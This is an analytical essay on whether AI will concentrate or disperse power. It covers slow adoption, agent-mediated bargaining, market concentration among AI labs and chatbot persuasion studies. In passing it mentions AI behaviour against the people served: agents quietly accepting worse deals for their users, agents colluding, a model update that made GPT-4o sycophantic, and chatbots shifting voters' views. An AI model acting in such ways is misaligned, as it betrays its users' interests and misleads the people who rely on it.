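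Electricity is one of the pluralists' main precedents. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are most harmful. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from what doctors already knew.

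A tool can also be widely used but have little effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If most employers take decades to adopt AI, owners can't suddenly stop depending on workers, and voters will see the change coming. Narayanan and Kapoor still list concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

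*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Organisations also adopt AI at very different speeds. OpenAI's researchers, for example, took up coding agents within months. Courts and regulators are likely to be much slower, partly for the good reason that their mistakes can do serious harm. Adoption could therefore be slow on average while AI companies pull further ahead of the institutions meant to check them.

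Some channels of influence hardly depend on organisations. Once millions of people use an assistant, one update from its maker can change the answers they all get. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar point about crime in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument is therefore most reassuring about AI replacing workers and officials. On persuasion, they rely on a separate prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

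Pluralists still hold that AI is a normal technology, even though models have become more capable. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers against embracing that view because of one product. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute it.

Researchers at the Berkman Klein Center and elsewhere propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Two agents might each process 90% of invoices correctly. If one fails only on foreign currencies, a clerk can take over those invoices, but if the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check every invoice, and the company saves much less labour.

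In May, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology* (the same title as the essay), to dispute Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. But they also wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This was a concession, since the original essay had called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents.

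They say the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with them about jobs because American growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. These figures fit slow adoption but are a weak test of it, because people who expect a sudden change later would also expect to see little so far.

### Making it cheap to organise

Slow adoption gives people time, but they still have to use it to organise. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI will help them do so. The economist Ronald Coase showed that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, the transaction costs of finding one another, negotiating and enforcing an agreement often exceed what people could gain from it. Krier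 expects everyone to have a personal AI agent that has learned its user's wishes and can negotiate with millions of other agents for pennies.

One of his examples is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra pollution would do each resident $120 of harm a year, or $1.2 million in all, and earn the factory $800,000. Organising would cost each resident $150 in time and legal fees, which is more than they would lose from the pollution, so they put up with it even though it harms them more than it benefits the factory. If agents cut the cost to $2 each, bargaining becomes worthwhile.

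Whether the residents have to pay then depends on the law. If they have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their permission. They want at least $1.2 million and it will pay at most $800,000, so it doesn't increase its emissions. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it not to. A payment of $1 million, or $100 each, leaves the factory $200,000 better off than polluting and each resident $18 better off than living with the pollution. The air is equally clean in both cases, but in the second the residents pay the factory $1 million a year. Krier accepts this and says democratic politics should settle who starts with which rights. Agents can therefore make a right more useful to the people who hold it, but a group without one still needs the support of legislators.

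Agents also don't solve the other half of Olson's problem, which is that each resident does best if the other 9,999 pay and she doesn't. An agent could promise to pay only if enough others do. This would reassure people who are afraid of paying alone, but someone who expects the rest to reach the target could still hold back.

When the residents hold the right, some of them may demand too much. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each member secretly states the least she would accept and software turns the answers into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. This works badly when people's minimums differ. Suppose 9,999 residents would each accept $50 and one, who has severe asthma, needs $1,000. The total harm is about $501,000, less than the factory's gain, so a deal should be possible. But paying everyone $1,000 would cost the factory $10 million. Paying people different amounts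 would be far cheaper, but it would reward those who exaggerate.

The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that such problems can get worse as the group grows. If only the members know their true losses and any of them can refuse, the chance of a deal can fall towards zero, even when the deal is worth making. Faster computers don't help, because they don't make people report their losses honestly. Krier's remedy is to tax people on the price they claim, so that exaggerating costs them money, but somebody must have the authority to collect the tax.

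His argument is stronger for groups held back mainly by the expense of organising. Large companies can also bargain more cheaply, but they could usually afford to bargain already, so the largest change should be for people who couldn't.

One such group is the writers, researchers and artists whose work AI companies use for training. Each contributes too little to negotiate alone. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that trusted intermediaries bargain for large numbers of them over payment and permitted uses. Even with cheap agents, antitrust law can still treat sellers who agree on terms together as an illegal cartel, and the three also ask governments to clarify or relax it.

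There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned experiment in which agents will help people at an event meet and negotiate community decisions. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a programme based on the same idea. Obadia (2026), who wrote the programme's founding document, was among those who commented on Krier's essay. Jurcys and Fenwick warn in *Copyright and Agentic Governance* that agents bargaining over creative work could also collude.

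### Agents that belong to someone else

A resident would probably rent her agent from a large technology company, which might also sell services to the factory. She might even need the agent to bargain with the company that made it. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that firms will design agents and make money from them, and that the results will depend on whether an agent works on only one platform or several. For instance, a retailer may offer a free shopping agent because the agent favours the retailer's products.

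Krier replies that competition will make agents loyal, because users can leave a bad one with almost no trouble. Changing assistants is fairly easy today, but the agents in his proposal would spend years learning what their users want. A user who left one would have to start again unless she could take that information with her, and the agent's maker has an obvious reason to make this difficult. Users also have to notice disloyalty before they can punish it. If an agent accepts $90 when it could have got $110, its user may never find out.

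Krier himself raises a more serious limit, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can always break a bargain with citizens because no higher authority can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records of bargains and automated audits will make cheating riskier. They probably would in a country where judges and voters can act on an audit's findings, but elsewhere a ruler could ignore them.

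### Dividing power on purpose

Buterin thinks ideas now spread faster than control, and he wants governments to force control to spread too. In *Balance of power* he points to the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging socket, and to bans on the non-compete agreements that stop employees from taking what they know to a rival. He also proposes higher taxes on more proprietary products, and adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. An independent app for reading a social network is one example. A similar rule for AI agents could let users move everything an agent had learned about them to a competitor.

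Such rules have to survive opposition from the companies they would weaken. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a near-total ban on non-compete agreements. Business groups sued, a federal court in Texas struck the ban down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

Forcing companies to share might also mainly help those who are already rich, since few of the people who can download a model's weights own a data centre. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models alone will disperse power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because it takes capital to profit from open ones.

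Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote *Plurality* (2024) with many online contributors. The book promotes technology that helps people who differ cooperate. If small groups can cooperate while staying separate, they can gain some of the advantages of size without giving one owner control.

One tool they favour is quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100, so people can show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Someone who spends 10,000 credits gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone who spends 100. But if they split those credits among 100 false accounts, each account can buy ten votes, for a total of 1,000. The method therefore needs a trustworthy system for establishing who is a real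 person, and whoever runs that system gains some power over the vote.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, borrow from constitutional design. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This describes how the systems function and doesn't imply that they are conscious or have rights. They trace how power moves among the four, whether it is economic, epistemic (influence over what people know), narrative, authoritative (the power to make binding rules) or physical. They want many centres of authority, as in a federal country, with each kind of actor able to check the others.

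Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, regard AI as a tool that people and organisations control. Their view seems better suited to an assistant that a company can retrain at will. Such an assistant isn't independent of the company the way Congress is independent of the president, and calling it a separate actor could help the company avoid blame. The four-actor scheme is more useful where no particular person decides the outcome, as when many employers' screening systems reject the same applicants.

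### What deliberation tools have achieved

Researchers have tested some tools for helping people reach agreement. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. Members of a small group each write down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement predicted to have the broadest support, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

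The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. When participants compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results. But the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, and the system's advantage over them was modest. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, while residents negotiating with a factory would have something to lose. The system doesn't check facts, and whoever operates it could slant the statements.

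Taiwan has used simpler software to help make actual rules. In 2015 a volunteer-run project called vTaiwan held a consultation on Uber using Polis, a program in which people agree or disagree with short statements. They can add statements but not reply to one another, which gives them less opportunity to quarrel. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that different groups support. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed on points such as insurance for passengers, and the government drew on those points when it wrote new rules for app-based taxis.

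By 2018 the project had dealt with 26 national issues, about 80% of which had led to some government action. That figure is limited evidence of the project's influence, because "action" can mean many things and the government might have taken some of it anyway. Participants volunteered, most of the issues concerned digital technology, and the government didn't have to follow the results.

A consultation in March 2024 dealt with the first of these problems. Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people, roughly representative of the population, to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, including ones with AI-generated videos of celebrities. The participants strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers. In July the legislature passed a law requiring this, which is quick for a new duty on some of the world's largest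 companies. But almost nobody defends fraudulent advertisements, so a proposal that divided voters or threatened a company Taiwan depended on would be a harder test.

### Wide access and misuse

Spreading control over AI also spreads the ability to do harm with it. A company can refuse to help someone plan a cyberattack, but it can't stop that person from removing the safeguards on a downloaded model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that encouraging open AI would make things worse if AI became uncontrollable. They still cautiously favour it because they worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about losing control of it.

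Buterin proposes developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology. His examples include better air filtration, early detection of epidemics and software that is much harder to break into. If someone released an engineered virus, clean indoor air would protect people whichever AI model the attacker had used, and it would give nobody a new way to dominate them.

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that restricting access can help for only a few months, because open models are only that far behind the most capable closed ones. They cite software that finds security flaws automatically as a precedent. For years, this software has worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download it. Defenders used it to repair their own systems, which they could examine more thoroughly than attackers could. For biological weapons,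 Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs much more than instructions.

To adopt defences, schools, hospitals and small government agencies would have to change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor say takes a long time, while attackers can start at once. They expect a rough transition, and they admit that the American government isn't good at the patient, coordinated work that defence requires. Their case against restricting access is therefore stronger than their case that defences will be ready.

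### Restraining companies without empowering the state

The alternative is to let only a few organisations have powerful AI and have governments watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that seriously tried this would have to license models, restrict open weights and control what researchers could publish. They say it is a worrying sign that the American government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

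Pluralists also point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The reversal suggests that checks on the state can work, though officials had less to lose by giving way once strong encryption was everywhere. They might be less willing to give up control of a technology that only a few companies could supply.

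In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that frontier AI poses real security risks but warns against leaving responsibility for it to intelligence agencies or political appointees. He would divide that responsibility between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This applies Madison's reasoning to the regulators, with the usual drawback that divided bodies act more slowly.

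Buterin has tried to design an emergency power that nobody could use selectively. In January 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, the world might cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to gain time to prepare. Large AI chips would run only if several international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would have to cover all the chips. No official could shut down one company and spare its rival. The bodies could still stop everyone at once, and a government that controlled enough of these bodies could demand a great deal in return for letting the chips run.

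## Does the AI industry stay competitive?

Pluralists mostly assume that several companies will keep making good AI, so people who dislike one company's terms can switch to another. Some economists and lawyers doubt this because AI resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Railways were the classic case. A second line between two towns costs about as much as the first, but if the first has room for everyone, the second doesn't allow any more people to travel.

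*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that a few companies also control the chips and cloud computing that the models need. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies that imitators will keep catching up with whoever makes the best model.

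### The cost of training

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it costs almost nothing. This can make costs subadditive, which means that one firm can produce a given quantity for less than two firms could by dividing it between them. If *C* is the total cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, each answer costs one cent to produce, and customers want 100 billion answers a year. One firm serving all of them would spend $2 billion, or two cents an answer. Two firms with half the customers each would both pay for training, so together they would spend $3 billion, or three cents an answer. If they then undercut each other until the price fell to one cent, neither would recover its training cost. An investor who foresaw this might not fund the second firm.

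Goldstein and Salib accept that AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, but they think the fixed costs are small compared with the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for answering users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. In the example above, if demand grew to a trillion answers, one firm would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion. The second firm would add 9% to the total cost rather than 50%. One firm would still be cheaper than two, so this would be a natural monopoly by the textbook definition, but customers might happily pay 9% more to have a choice.

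The market has grown. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. But developing models is also expensive, and the cost of the final training run leaves out most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cited an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research computing on final runs. If that ratio held for GPT-5, its computing would have cost closer to $10 billion than $1 billion, and OpenAI would have to spend heavily again on the next model.

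Goldstein and Salib have a better argument about fast followers, companies that copy the leader some months later. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now use what DeepSeek learned.

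Smaller AI developers may be able to stay close to the leader for two reasons. Better methods roughly halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. Performance also improves slowly as computing power increases, so a developer that spends far less than the leader can end up only slightly behind.

But the cost of the largest training runs is doubling every eight months, according to another estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite. If both trends continued for two years, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million, but training the leading model would cost $8 billion. Vipra and Korinek expected a similar pattern in 2023, with very few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it. So the two sides disagree less about costs than about whether a company gains much from being a few months ahead.

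### What users' data is worth

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that popular products improve fastest. A company with more users collects more data about what they ask and which answers they like, uses it to improve its model, and attracts still more users. A small early lead could then become impossible to overcome. Vipra and Korinek shared the worry about training costs but thought that such effects were "relatively minor".

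Goldstein and Salib think they have become even less important since companies began to rely on reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress depends mainly on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments for models to practise in. Too much data about what users like can even do harm, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

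User data could matter again if models have to learn from real work. Goldstein and Salib suggest, for example, that an AI electrician might learn by watching video of a job and directing a person's hands. They doubt that the amount of data would be decisive even then. But thousands of good practice environments cost a lot to build, and that cost is the same however many customers a company has. Reinforcement learning may therefore make user data a weaker cause of concentration and fixed costs a stronger one.

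### Who leads and who gets the customers

Early evidence went against the prediction of a natural monopoly. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. When users compared answers from the top four labs' models, the best was expected to beat the fourth-best only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which the paper takes as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The paper describes "fierce competition" but still warns that the market could tip towards one firm.

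The lead on the Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, passed from one company to another six times between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Release date | Model that took the lead | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
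| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

The six changes of lead make the contest look more even than it was. OpenAI regained the lead within a month each time and was behind for only 66 days of the year. Some margins are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so one could reasonably call several of the changes ties.

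The best score didn't guarantee the most customers. Anthropic never led in this table, but Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers, which don't cover 2026. Goldstein and Salib would probably attribute the pattern to differences between products, since a customer may prefer one model for writing code and another for mathematics, and pay for both.

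A market can change leaders often and still be highly concentrated. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. They call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On Menlo's estimates, the squared shares of these three companies alone added up to about 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. OpenAI lost nearly half its share, but mostly to two other very large companies.

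Menlo estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of business use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier, although many were free to download. This may be changing. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

### What falling prices show

AI prices have fallen sharply, whereas a monopolist would normally raise them. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) when it launched in April 2025, and the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. The price of a finished task has probably fallen less, because newer models often produce far more text while working out an answer.

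Low prices are weaker evidence of lasting competition than they appear. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer, which is how both firms in the earlier example lost their billion. A price war could therefore be the normal state of a competitive industry or the early stage of a monopoly, while investors cover the losses and wait for rivals to give up. Goldstein and Salib, writing when the leading labs were still losing money, attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm while the spending continues. It will be easier to judge when investors stop adding money and the companies have to pay for training out of sales.

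Goldstein and Salib think a little market power would help here. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on how the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, which is the idea behind patents. In AI, the leading company could charge high prices for some months until rivals caught up, and those profits would pay for the next advance. Goldstein and Salib therefore advise governments to leave the market for models alone for now. Narechania and Sitaraman would act early because they fear that the companies will soon be powerful enough to block new rules. They would, for example, require companies that control chips, cloud services or models to serve rivals on equal terms.

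This argument is about how to get the best products at the lowest price. Even if it is entirely right, citizens could still end up worse off, because a few months of exclusive access to a new capability may give a bigger advantage in politics than in sales.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index, a gap of about 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to establish a trend. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and, in October 2026, of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter much more for power.

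Four months sounds reassuring, but as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of two economies, the same delay means a larger gap when the leader is moving faster. If capability doubles at regular intervals, then

follower's capability ÷ leader's capability = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

| Time in which capability doubles | Capability of a follower four months behind, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
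| 12 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 6%, or one sixteenth |

If AI began to speed up its own development, the time it takes capability to double could shorten from four months to one. A developer that stayed four months behind the leader would then fall from half the leader's capability to a sixteenth.

The gap can also grow without any acceleration. Suppose capability is measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and this length doubles every four months. If the leader can handle 10-hour tasks and the follower 5-hour tasks, then a year later they can handle 80-hour and 40-hour tasks. The follower still has half the leader's capability, but the difference has grown from 5 hours to 40.

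A short lag can also coincide with a large gap when the leading models have just improved sharply. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The lag measures how recently the leaders reached the follower's current score and doesn't account for how far they have moved since.

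Whether the gap between open-weight models and the most capable ones matters depends on the task. Someone filling in a tax return needs only a model that is good enough, and once an open-weight model is, nobody can charge a monopoly price for that task. This is why Goldstein and Salib say monopoly prices are possible only for things that open models can't yet do. But a hospital defending its network needs to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, so a good-enough model may not protect it if the attacker has a better one. Many struggles for power are closer to the hospital's situation.

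### Chips and data centres

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They accept that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models, and that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains that competition among models would otherwise pass on to the public.

The market shares that Stead and Hobbs reported for Nvidia's chips, TSMC's factories and the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google support that concern. Further up the supply chain, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make the smallest chips, at up to $200 million per machine, according to Narechania and Sitaraman.

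A supplier in this position can influence who competes even if it never raises its prices. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how TSMC gave priority to Apple during shortages and Apple reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips at the time. Cloud companies can charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, and some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. A cloud provider that also sells AI products can favour them over products from companies that rent its computers.

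Open-weight models offer limited protection against concentration in the AI industry. A small company can download a model for free, but to serve millions of people it usually has to rent computers from one of the large cloud companies. Some licences also keep out the strongest potential rivals. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

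Nvidia faces new competitors, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which have all designed their own AI chips. Goldstein and Salib treat Google's chips as a serious challenge. But this competition comes mostly from companies that already own data centres and make models. If it succeeds, customers will have more choice of chips, but a newcomer may need its own chips, data centres and models to compete on equal terms.

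On the evidence so far, Goldstein and Salib are mostly right that companies behind the leaders can make good models, and Narechania and Sitaraman are right that a few companies control what those companies need to make and run them. This concentration also makes it easier for governments to restrict AI in other countries, because they have only a handful of suppliers to give orders to. The United States has used this to limit exports of advanced chips to China.

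### Capabilities kept for selected customers

Imitation is easiest when anyone can use the leading model, because competitors can test it to see what is possible and train their own models on its answers. However, Vipra and Korinek cite research finding that early models trained on ChatGPT's answers could imitate it on general questions but lacked the range of the leading models.

In 2026 the leading companies began to hold back more of their best work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. But the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful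 cyber tools* (2026). Google also restricted initial access to its new Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another model, which it had kept entirely to itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

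There are good reasons for some of these limits. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the company's critical level of cyber risk, and a tool that finds security flaws can help people exploit them as well as repair them. But restricted access also weakens the argument from imitation, because competitors can't study a model they can't use. Comparisons based on release dates also miss any earlier private use. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind.

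Restrictions will probably delay imitation rather than prevent it, because training keeps getting cheaper and researchers elsewhere can make the same discoveries. If the six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities also applied to the restricted version of Astra, open-weight models would match it around March or April 2027. Until then, OpenAI would have considerable influence over which banks, hospitals and governments could use the restricted version to repair their systems first.

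Such choices can also serve a company's private interests. Vipra and Korinek recount that OpenAI let a few partners build on GPT-4 before its public release in 2023, which led to accusations of cronyism. One partner was Stripe, a payments company in which Sam Altman had invested. Governments can also decide who gets access, as the United States did with its order barring foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models.

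Followers may also stop giving their models away once they catch up. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta published its early Llama models partly because it was too far behind to compete in any other way. By April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind the leader on the Epoch index, and Meta offered it only through its own service. But Meta published another model's weights in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). The protection that open-weight models provide still depends on companies finding it profitable to publish them, or on governments paying for it.

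### Competitors in business, allies in politics

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies compete hard and are still "immensely powerful". In this scenario, by 2045 the four leading companies have automated about 6% of the world economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition keeps their profit margins near 1%, about the same as an American grocery chain's, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit. Wealth might even become more equal, because most of the gains would go to people other than the companies' shareholders.

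Goldstein and Salib don't explain what the companies' power would consist of, but it could come from several sources. Each company would spend about $9.9 trillion a year, so whole regions might depend on where it built its data centres. A government that ran its tax office and hospitals on one company's models might be reluctant to provoke that company, even if it had negotiated an excellent price. Each company could also spend $1 billion a year on politics by using 1% of its profits.

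Competition would still limit some uses of this power. A company that raised its prices or slanted its assistant's answers could lose customers if they noticed and could switch. A threat to withdraw a service would also be less frightening if a rival could replace it within weeks. This is probably why Korinek and Vipra see competition policy as a check on power. They warn that if a few companies controlled AI able to do any cognitive work, the result could be "an unprecedented accumulation of power".

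But companies that compete for customers often want the same laws. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft, which compete directly in AI, both pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. Like the manufacturers in Mancur Olson's argument, four companies can organise this kind of campaign much more easily than millions of customers can oppose it. Forty AI companies would find it harder to act together, but the frontier has never had nearly that many.

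Competition between companies in one country also does little to divide power between countries. A Canadian ministry can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but all three have to obey the American government.

Competition divides political power most effectively when rivals benefit from different laws. A company that sells access to a closed model may welcome strict licensing, because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals may not be able to. A company that gives its models away would have good reason to oppose it. Legislators would then hear from well-funded experts on both sides, and each company would have a reason to expose what the other was asking for.

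## Does AI persuasion favour those with the most resources?

If several companies sell good models, rival campaigns can all buy a chatbot that argues for them. Whether influence stays divided then depends on how well the chatbots persuade and whether a rich campaign gets more out of them than a poor one. Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness in very large experiments. They have much less direct evidence on who benefits, although the experiments show a lot about what money can buy.

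### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement, and the rest form a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' average final ratings is an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

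Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The control group ends at 47, perhaps because the question made people think, and the chatbot group ends at 56. The effect is the difference of 9 percentage points between the groups, not the chatbot group's full rise of 11. This doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, in which case someone who started at 20 would end at 29 and still disagree, or 18% of people might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move.

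### How persuasive chatbots are

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science*), had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

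People may be harder to persuade about a candidate than about a policy such as bus fares. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in 25 American participants, and one in 10 Canadian and Polish participants, switched their voting intention. A third of the American effect remained after a month.

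*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reported that the effect in the United States was about four times that of television advertisements from recent presidential elections. But the participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that real campaigns might not produce the same effects.

Unlike those two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI against people who persuade for a living, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Prizes went up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

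| Who argued | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
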